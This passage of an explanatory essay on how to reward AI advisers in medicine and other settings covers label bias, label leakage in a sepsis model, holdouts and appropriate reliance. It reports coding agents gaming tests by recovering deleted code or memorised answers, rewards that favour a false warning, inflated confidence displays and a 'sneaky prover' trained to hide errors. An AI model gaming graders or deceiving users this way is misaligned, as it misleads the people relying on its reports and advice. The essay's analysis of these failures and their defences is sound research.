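| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, yet people who used the chatbot trained on them would on average have been better off buying nothing.

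Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer does, not on what the chatbot led them to expect, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This removes a reason to deceive, but it doesn't correct honest mistakes. If an adviser and the simulator both wrongly treat two drugs as safe together, the simulated patient will recover and the doctor will approve of the advice.

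This weakness doesn't show in the shop because a table lists every product's true features. Medicine has no such table, and a simulator that could reliably predict what would happen to each patient could give the advice itself. The reward is also still a rating, so hindsight feedback is better described as well-informed acceptance than as ground truth.

Another gap in the human study is that people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot talked out of a good purchase never learned it was good. This is the bail problem again, and it would matter more for an adviser that talks people out of treatment.

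### When is it acceptable to withhold advice?

Silent mode is relatively easy to justify before launch, because nobody yet knows whether the advice helps and patients get the same care as before. It becomes harder to justify if the hidden output reveals serious problems that doctors are missing, so a hospital should decide beforehand what it will do in that case.

A holdout after launch is more troubling. Chislett and colleagues point out that the usual defence of a randomised trial is that doctors don't know which treatment is better. A hospital that keeps using a score presumably believes it helps, so it can't use this defence. It would be withholding a useful score from some patients to keep it accurate for the rest.

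A holdout can do less harm than the alternatives. Suppose again that doctors treat 95% of patients like the original one when they see the score and 80% when they don't. Among 10,000 such patients, a 5% holdout would lead to about 26 additional complications. If the hospital instead retrained without a holdout, and the falsely reassuring score made doctors treat only 70%, there would be about 875 additional complications. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use a holdout. However, the hospital could also keep the old score, which may be the best choice if patients and treatments are changing slowly.

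Chislett and colleagues compare two scores. SPARRA predicts whether people in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors can see the score but also know a lot else about their patients, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be small and slow, so Chislett and colleagues think a holdout could be justified. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Withholding its alerts could lead to deaths, which they consider a gross violation of research ethics even with consent. But an inaccurate sepsis score is also very dangerous, so this model needs good data more than SPARRA does, even though a holdout is less acceptable.

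Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Seriously ill people may also be unable to consent. Choosing whole clinics at random gives every patient in a clinic the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Whichever method a hospital uses, patients in the holdout should be able to get any treatment they would otherwise have had. Chislett and colleagues also warn that holding people out without their consent could damage trust in the health system.

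A hospital could borrow Stripe's idea and vary the chance that it hides a score from doctors. It might hide 5% of scores near the treatment threshold, where doctors could reasonably decide either way, and none that signal immediate danger. It would then have no outcomes unaffected by the scores for its sickest patients, and would have to rely on data from a silent run before the launch or on differences between doctors.

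## What if the ground truth is wrong?

Developers who train an adviser on outcomes usually test it on the same kind of outcomes. If the labels are faulty, the adviser learns the fault and the test doesn't reveal it. A label may measure the wrong thing, record an expert's mistaken opinion, or contain the decision the advice was supposed to inform. An automatic grader can also give full marks to a model that hasn't done the task.

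### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the systems use software to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example of such software at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

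The score was supposed to reflect patients' future health needs, but no database records those, so the developer trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to getting care. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and this one did so even though race wasn't among its inputs.

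Black patients at the score that led to automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, since patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call this fault *label choice bias* and warn that no basic check can detect it. To find it, someone has to write down what the model should ideally predict and compare that with what it actually predicts.

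The 2019 study also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
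| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, yet the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer of the original program confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

Doctors who saw the original scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore weak protection against a bad label.

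More inputs can even make things worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case to examine which inputs a model should use. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are slightly sicker than average but cost less because they seldom go. Adding distance to the model's inputs will improve its predictions of cost but also move these patients down the list.

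### Labels that record an expert's opinion

Developers of medical AI often get their labels from specialists. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers in an American hospital's radiology department evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported high accuracy for all five, and the hospital then tested the tools on its own patients.

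| Tool | Developer's labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | One neuroradiologist |
| Estimates a child's bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Finds urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists | Two radiologists in agreement |
| Finds cancer in mammograms | Biopsies | One radiologist |
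| Classifies breast ultrasounds | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. The tumour tool's outline included half the patient's scalp. These results don't prove that the developers' labels were bad, because the hospital's labels were mostly opinions too. For the two breast tools, the hospital used weaker evidence than the developers did. One manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist were both often wrong.

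The disappointing results made the managers ask how accurate their own experts were, and they realised they didn't know. When they put one of their own tumour labels on a screen, they disagreed about how to draw it. Radiologists also differ in their estimates of bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases.

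If the radiologist who supplies the labels is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, a tool that is always right will appear to be 85% accurate, and one that copies all the radiologist's labels, including the mistakes, will score 100%. A tool that scores 95% may therefore be worse than one that scores 85%.

Labels can also be worse than the usual judgments of the experts who provide them. The radiologists who read images for the mammogram tool's study didn't look at the patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted people and software to have the same information. Radiologists normally rely on earlier scans, and Lebovitz and colleagues say ignoring them would count as malpractice.

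A tool with uncertain labels may still be useful. The hospital continued with three of the five tools. It was willing to accept some errors from the chest tool, which only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement. The hospital had no such reason to continue with the breast tools, and it couldn't tell whether they would help.

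### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn doctors before a patient develops sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis will usually order blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders go into the medical record that the model uses as input. The model can therefore look accurate by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because the inputs reveal the answer that the model is supposed to predict.

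*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times, each time using only predictions made before a certain point. Accuracy again measures ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

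| Predictions included | Accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row shows how well the model does when a warning could still give the doctor new information. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same as the 4.9% rate among all patients in the study.

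Leakage explains only part of the drop, because sepsis is also harder to predict when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs and patients' histories but no orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first order, the comparison model's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop between the last two rows may therefore come from the harder task, and the rest from leakage. The study also covers only one medical centre. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

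A doctor's suspicion can affect the label as well as the model's inputs. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that diagnoses in medical records may reflect a clinician's judgement instead of standard criteria. Suppose a hospital trains an adviser on a label that counts every patient doctors treated for sepsis as having had it. If the adviser raises 100 false alarms and doctors respond to 30 of them with antibiotics, the label will count those 30 as correct. If doctors dismiss a correct alarm and never diagnose the patient, the label will count the alarm as a mistake. Training on this label therefore rewards the adviser when doctors accept its advice, even if the developer calls the label ground truth.

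The label can also have the wrong time. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before sepsis onset under Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use as their label. A warning four hours before that onset would count as early, but these clinicians would typically have started antibiotics three hours before the warning.

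### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can't flatter an automatic test, but it can pass one in ways the developer didn't intend. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, had already exploited a reward based on users' behaviour, and a newer version exploited tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) explains that the company creates training tasks by removing a feature from a working program. The model must rewrite the feature, and the program's tests determine the reward. As the model became more capable, it sometimes recovered parts of the deleted material from leftover files. Cursor discovered this using monitoring tools that are themselves AI agents.

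The recovered code may well have worked, so the tests may have been right about the program, but they were a poor measure of whether the model could have written the code itself. A programmer who had lost some work might be glad if an assistant recovered it, but a model that earns its reward this way isn't learning to write features that don't exist yet. A medical adviser could have a similar problem if its developers forgot to remove a billing code that gives away the diagnosis. It would score well on old records and fail with new patients, who don't have the code yet.

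Other teams have had the same problem. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training found existing fixes in a project's history or copied the required code from elsewhere on the system. The researchers removed this material and protected the test files from changes. Models can also remember answers from earlier training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular coding benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce its official solutions from memory.

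How much models cheat depends partly on what the task allows. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that no agent cheated on a set of math competition problems, but its automatic check flagged most runs on another task. Developers can therefore prevent some gaming by designing a better task and grader, without first making the model more honest.

Several recent studies include ways of testing the grader:

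- **Try it on known answers.** For *Aletheia*, a collection of programming problems, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) ran each problem's tests on solutions that people had already submitted and that were known to be right or wrong. They dropped the problem if its tests accepted fewer than 90% of the right solutions or rejected fewer than 90% of the wrong ones.
- **Keep a stricter grader in reserve.** The researchers behind *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deliberately trained models with a grader that was easy to fool, and used a stricter one only for auditing. If a model's pass rate rises on the first grader but not on the second, it is probably gaming the first.
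- **Set an impossible task.** *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. Every correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes them all must have cheated.

The impossible tasks also show how a wrong label can reward cheating in training. The agents had instructions to follow the rules and report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Rewarding them for passing the tests would have given full reward to agents that cheated and none to agents that followed these instructions.

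### Isn't every label somebody's opinion?

A sceptic could conclude that ground truth is just acceptance by better-qualified people. A pathologist interprets the biopsy, programmers write the tests, and a committee decides what counts as sepsis. If so, rewarding agreement with ground truth differs only in degree from rewarding acceptance.

Much of this is true. A rushed specialist who sees the adviser's answer before giving an opinion provides a label hardly better than a user's click on "accept". People also have to choose what to measure, and the choice between cost and illness depends partly on what the programme is for. But sources of labels differ in four ways that matter for training.

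| | Time to judge | Independent of the advice? | Access to later facts | Can the adviser influence the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor responding to a warning | Often seconds | No | None | Yes, directly |
| Experts reviewing the case blind | Minutes or hours | Mostly | Sometimes | Only through what the doctor did or wrote |
| Biopsy | Days | Yes, if the pathologist hasn't seen the advice | It is one | Only by affecting who has one |

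The first three are largely differences of degree. More time and later facts reduce the number of mistakes and make it possible to correct them. If a biopsy contradicts a radiologist's diagnosis, the developer can change the label. A click can't be corrected like this because it remains an accurate record of what the user did.

Whether the adviser can influence the judge makes a more fundamental difference. Suppose an adviser is right with probability $q$, the judge rejects right answers at a rate $m$, and the judge's false positive rate is $f$. If the adviser gets one point whenever the judge approves, its expected reward is

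$$(1-m)q + f(1-q) = f + (1-m-f)q.$$

If the adviser can't affect $m$ or $f$, and $m + f < 1$, it can earn more reward only by being right more often. For example, if a judge rejects 10% of right answers and approves 20% of wrong ones, an adviser that is right 80% of the time earns 0.76 on average, and one that is right 65% of the time earns about 0.66. The judge still ranks the two correctly despite these errors.

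Now suppose the less accurate adviser learns to write so convincingly that the judge approves 70% of its wrong answers. Its reward rises to 0.83, which is higher than the better adviser's, even though its accuracy hasn't improved. Training on approval had this kind of effect on the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

This answers only part of the objection, because the calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake in every case. The health-cost label was independent of the advice but still wrong in a consistent direction, and training reproduced that error. Protecting a label from the adviser's influence stops training from making the label less accurate, but it doesn't correct mistakes that were there from the start, so developers have to look for those separately.

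The objection also doesn't apply to every label. Developers who deliberately insert a bug know it is there even if reviewers disagree, so they can use such bugs to measure how often their human judges are wrong.

### Checks that developers can run

Blind labelling is probably the easiest check to start with. Labellers should see everything an expert would normally use, including earlier scans, but not the adviser's answer or the user's response to it. Hiding which cases had advice isn't always enough, because the advice may have changed the notes the labellers read, as it did in Kenya. Having labellers repeat some cases weeks later shows how consistent they are.

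Using several sources reduces mistakes if the sources make different ones. If three radiologists are each wrong 15% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 6% of cases:

$$3 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.85 + 0.15^3 \approx 0.06.$$

If all three radiologists learned the same faulty rule, the majority could be wrong as often as each of them. A biopsy or a year's follow-up for some of the patients may then help more than adding a fourth radiologist. Developers can also compare several possible labels before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to do this for the health-cost problem, and found that this was enough to identify the least biased label.

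When the sources disagree, developers should find out why, since the reason may be a vague definition rather than a careless labeller. They should do the same when the adviser disagrees with the label, and also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the adviser has learned to repeat 60 of the mistakes. A review of disagreements can find at most the other 40, and correcting only those will make the adviser look more accurate than it is.

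Finally, developers should settle the labels before anyone sees the advice. An expert can record a diagnosis before looking at the adviser's answer. If the outcome hasn't happened yet, developers can at least decide in advance what will count as sepsis, who will determine it and when. They should also record the time of every order and test, so that they can leave out anything entered after the doctor first suspected the disease, as Kamran and colleagues did.

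## Does correct advice help if people ignore it?

A warning that a doctor ignores doesn't protect the patient, however accurate it is. This is the main argument for rewarding acceptance. Suppose that in 100 cases, one adviser gives 95 right answers and users follow 10 of them, while another gives 80 right answers and users follow 50 of them. The less accurate adviser does more good, unless users also follow many of its wrong answers. Rewarding correctness alone doesn't train a model to make its right answers persuasive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a question-answering model only for correctness, the judges found its explanations unconvincing.

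Too many warnings can also make people ignore all of them. Suppose an adviser reports 10 real dangers and 10 false ones, and doctors heed 60% of its warnings, so they avoid 6 of the real dangers on average. A more sensitive version reports 14 real dangers and 86 false ones, but doctors tired of false alarms heed only 10% of its warnings and avoid 1.4 dangers on average. A reward that scores each warning separately doesn't account for this, because much of the harm from a false alarm is that people become less likely to heed later warnings. OpenAI limited its code reviewer's false alarms for this reason.

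People sometimes reject advice because they know something the adviser doesn't. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes Alibaba's software for choosing box sizes, which didn't account for items that fold or compress, so warehouse workers could pack some orders in smaller boxes than it recommended. But in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants overrode their software 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77%. Their changes helped with products whose sales were growing, for which the software had little past data, and hurt with products in decline. The researchers needed data on profits, not just a log of overrides, to tell which changes helped.

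People don't always learn from experience to follow good advice, either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people see a result only when they act. For example, a doctor who ignores a recommendation to take a biopsy may never learn that it would have found cancer. In some situations, even a rational doctor never discovers how good the adviser is and keeps occasionally overruling it.

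### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is a better goal than acceptance. Neither the acceptance rate nor the adviser's accuracy measures it. In the following example, two groups of doctors use the same adviser for yes-or-no decisions. The table covers 100 cases per group in which the doctor initially disagreed with the adviser, so exactly one of them was right.

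| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases where the adviser was right | 60 | 60 |
| Cases where doctors followed the adviser | 60 | 60 |
| Right advice followed | 55 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 35 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 52 |

The adviser is equally accurate for both groups, and both accept its advice at the same rate. But the doctors in group 1 can tell good advice from bad, while those in group 2 follow right and wrong advice equally often and would have done better by accepting all of it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the share of right advice that people follow in such cases *relative AI reliance*, and the share of wrong advice that they reject *relative self-reliance*.

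*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether people were right to do so. Trust ratings don't show this either, because people may trust an adviser more when it agrees with them, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

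Even careful users can't do well on both measures if right and wrong advice look identical. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people's decisions with the best ones they could make by combining their own first prediction with the AI's recommendation. People who fall short of that benchmark are using the advice badly, but if the benchmark itself is low, the adviser needs to provide better information.

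Users would benefit from knowing when the adviser is likely to be wrong. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Suppose adviser A is right in 80 of 100 cases but sounds equally sure every time, so users always follow it and get 80 right. Adviser B is right in only 70, but it sounds sure of 60 answers, and 57 of those are right. If users follow those 60 and decide the other 40 cases themselves with 70% accuracy, they get 57 + 28 = 85 right.

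Several common kinds of explanation, including similar examples and lists of the features behind a prediction, had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Showing the AI's uncertainty didn't help either. Second opinions worked better, as did *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them commit to their own first. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results may not apply to doctors.

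Explanations can do harm. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking experiment in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

### Training an adviser for the team's score

If the goal is good decisions, developers could train for those directly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, do this for a user who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses $\beta$ points. Solving the problem alone costs $\lambda$ points of effort and gives the right answer with probability $a$. A rational user who believes the AI's stated confidence accepts its answer if that confidence is at least

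$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a user who never makes mistakes, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user solves the case alone, so the AI's accuracy doesn't matter. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected score. On most of the datasets, the models gave up some accuracy on doubtful cases and became confident about more of the others.

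One task was to predict which hospital patients would die. A simple model trained for the team raised the team's expected score from 0.69 with an ordinary model to 0.76, although its own accuracy was slightly lower (87.7% instead of 88.1%). But the expected score is higher for a right answer at 99% confidence than for the same answer at 80%, even though the user accepts both. When Bansal and colleagues counted only the correctness of the decisions and the effort they took, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and this score fell on all four real datasets. The experiments show that a less accurate model can raise the team's expected score, but they don't provide a reliable way to train a better teammate.

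This kind of training isn't manipulative in itself, because it rewards the model for decisions that benefit the user. However, the developer has to choose $\beta$, and one who underestimates the harm of mistakes may train a model whose advice users accept too readily. The experiments also used a formula in place of a real user. Bansal and colleagues warn that relying completely on confident advice, as the simulated user does, can be dangerous in practice.

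### When people follow only part of the advice

People often follow some recommendations and not others, for reasons the adviser can't see. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they would have done without advice. They show that the best plan for someone who follows all of it can be worse than no advice for someone who follows only part of it.

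Suppose a standard drug cures 60 of 100 patients. A new drug cures 65 if doctors also order weekly blood tests to adjust the dose, but only 40 if they don't. The best advice is to prescribe the new drug and order the tests. If doctors follow each part 70% of the time, 30 patients stay on the standard drug, 49 get the new drug with tests, and 21 get it without. About 58 of the 100 recover, fewer than the 60 who would have recovered if the adviser had said nothing. Recommending the new drug helps only if doctors follow the advice about tests more than 80% of the time.

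Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring this problem can be arbitrarily large, and they show how to calculate the best recommendations for a given $\theta$. At 70%, their method would recommend the standard drug.

This comes close to omission, since the doctor never hears about a better treatment, even though the adviser's goal is the patient's recovery and not the doctor's agreement. It would be more honest to explain that the new drug is better with weekly tests and worse without them. The calculation also treats $\theta$ as fixed, but Penda Health's experience suggests that coaching can raise it.

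Alibaba's approach is easier to defend. Researchers predicted which box-size recommendations workers would probably overrule and changed them. Workers then departed from the advice 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saved is evidence of a real improvement because it doesn't depend on whether workers liked the advice.

### Exaggerated confidence

People often give good advice too little weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether an AI could correct this by overstating its confidence. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, by marking a point on a scale that showed both their answer and their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could change their own, which they did about half the time. The researchers trained a model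 to predict these changes and used it to choose the confidence display that should make the final answers most accurate.

The method never changes which answer the AI recommends. If the AI's real confidence in that answer is $p$, it displays a confidence $r$ such that

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now control the exaggeration. With both set to 1, for example, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%.

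In a test with British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. The main reason is probably that the AI was right about 90% of the paintings, while people on their own were right about 64%, so almost anything that made them follow the AI more would have helped. If users have information that the AI lacks, pushing them to follow it could make their decisions worse.

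This method is manipulative because it gives people a false number to change what they do. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that it can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They also didn't study how people adapt over time. Users who notice that answers shown with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time might start to discount everything the adviser tells them. An honest alternative would be to tell people how their own accuracy compares with the AI's.

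### One unwelcome warning

Several proposals reward a combination of truth and acceptance, and a single case shows how they differ. A doctor is about to prescribe ibuprofen to a patient with failing kidneys, who has asked for it by name. The adviser is 90% sure that the drug would do harm. It can keep quiet or give one of three warnings:

- **Plain.** It advises against the drug. Doctors accept this 20% of the time.
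- **With evidence.** It quotes the latest kidney test and suggests paracetamol instead. Doctors accept this 40% of the time.
- **False.** It claims that the drug is certain to put the patient on dialysis. Doctors accept this 60% of the time.

The table uses invented numbers to show the expected reward for each choice. The reward for the doctor's decision is 1 if the doctor accepts a correct warning and −1 if the doctor accepts a wrong one. The reward for justified acceptance is 1 if the doctor accepts a correct warning or rejects a wrong one, 0 if the doctor rejects a correct one, and −1 if the doctor accepts a wrong one.

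| What the developer rewards | Silence | Plain | With evidence | False |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptance, using Cursor's formula | 0 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| The doctor's decision | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Justified acceptance | Not scored | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Truth for content, acceptance for form | Not allowed | 0.20 | 0.40 | Not allowed |

Three of the four rewards favour the false warning. Rewarding the doctor's decision does give the adviser a reason to speak up, since even the plain warning scores better than none. But the adviser's recommendation is usually right, so a lie that makes more doctors follow it earns a higher reward. The lie would help patients on average, but it would also sway doctors who have a good reason to refuse, such as when a patient is dying and pain relief matters more than avoiding kidney damage.

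A developer could instead reward advice for what readers learn from it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a model to write text that lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts. This training would penalize a warning that makes a 90% risk look like a certainty.

Collecting real people's decisions for training is slow, but simulating those decisions can be misleading. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people trying to tell whether a text was written by AI were right only 51.3% of the time, while a language model told to act like them was right 76.4% of the time. Simulated doctors might likewise be much better than real ones at spotting bad advice, and an AI adviser trained on them would then be badly prepared for real use.

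### Rewarding acceptance only when the advice is right

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, applied a version of justified acceptance to trivia questions. A model wrote ten responses to each question. A second model read each response with the answer itself removed and decided whether it sounded convincing enough to accept. Training favoured convincing wording for right answers and unconvincing wording for wrong ones, and treated a convincing wrong answer as the worst result.

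People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the model after training, and about as many right ones. The model hedged more when unsure and said more often that it didn't know. This is encouraging because the training helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and didn't just change how often they accepted answers.

The points in the table show why. If a warning is right with probability $q$ and accepted with probability $p$, its expected reward is

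$$(3q-2)p + (1-q).$$

A higher chance of acceptance therefore raises the reward only if $q$ is above two thirds. If the adviser were only 50% sure about the ibuprofen, it would get more reward by sounding doubtful.

This scheme has two gaps. A wrong answer that everyone rejects gets the same reward as a right one that everyone accepts, so developers would also need to reward accuracy. The training also checks only the final answer, not the supporting details. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that language models often invent details that make them sound knowledgeable, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. The false dialysis claim likewise goes unpenalized because the recommendation it accompanies is right.

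### Letting acceptance decide only the form

The approach in the last row of the table rules out both silence and lies. Developers train the recommendation and every factual claim on ground truth, then use doctors' responses to choose among accurate ways of presenting them. In the ibuprofen case, the adviser would give the warning and the evidence for it.

Training on ground truth also leaves room for tact. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project whose researchers distinguish *numerical sycophancy*, in which the answer moves towards the user's belief, from *verbal sycophancy*, which is flattery or reassurance in the wording. Raphaël Raux, one of the researchers, compares an adviser to a friend, whose advice people may take better when it is given kindly. But softening a message can backfire if someone needs to hear it directly. The team is running experiments to find out when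 an agreeable tone improves decisions and for whom.

However, wording can have a large influence even when the content stays the same. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparable shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. When the AI framed the same recommendation and evidence around the participant's circumstances and values, the proportion who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

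No ranking in this experiment was objectively best, so the experiment shows influence, not harm. But an adviser that learned how to frame its advice from what people accepted could learn to influence them in this way, and their ratings might not reveal it. Letting the adviser control timing is also risky, because a warning that appears after the patient has left does little good. Developers would need to set a deadline for each warning and approve the possible wordings. They would also need to test each wording on wrong warnings, because a wording that raises acceptance of wrong warnings as much as correct ones is harmful persuasion.

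### Explanations that people can check

A doctor can check the warning with evidence by opening the kidney test. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check, using school maths problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
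2. A larger model, the *prover*, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that did.
3. A new verifier trained on these solutions as well, and the process repeated.

The researchers also trained provers on each reward separately. A prover trained on correctness alone became very accurate, but its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. Training on the verifier's approval alone could push the share of correct answers below 20%. With the combined reward, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people found its solutions easier to judge. It was still less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a *legibility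 tax*.

The method also produces a model, the "sneaky prover", skilled at hiding mistakes. People became worse at spotting its errors as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the study may have been flawed.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the answer. The translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. This method also bases the content on what is correct and the wording on what will be accepted, with the advantage that the verifier has been trained against deliberate deception. But Kim and Lee used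 small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Asking people to check more isn't always better, because extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues analyse a procedure in which a person checks a claim in small steps and rejects it as soon as one fails. Suppose a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check. Only about 3% of false claims then pass five checks. But if each check also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim, only about 77% of true claims pass all five.

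The ibuprofen warning may need only one check, which takes a few seconds. There is no such quick check for a risk score that combines hundreds of measurements, so a doctor deciding whether to believe it has to look at how often its past forecasts were right.
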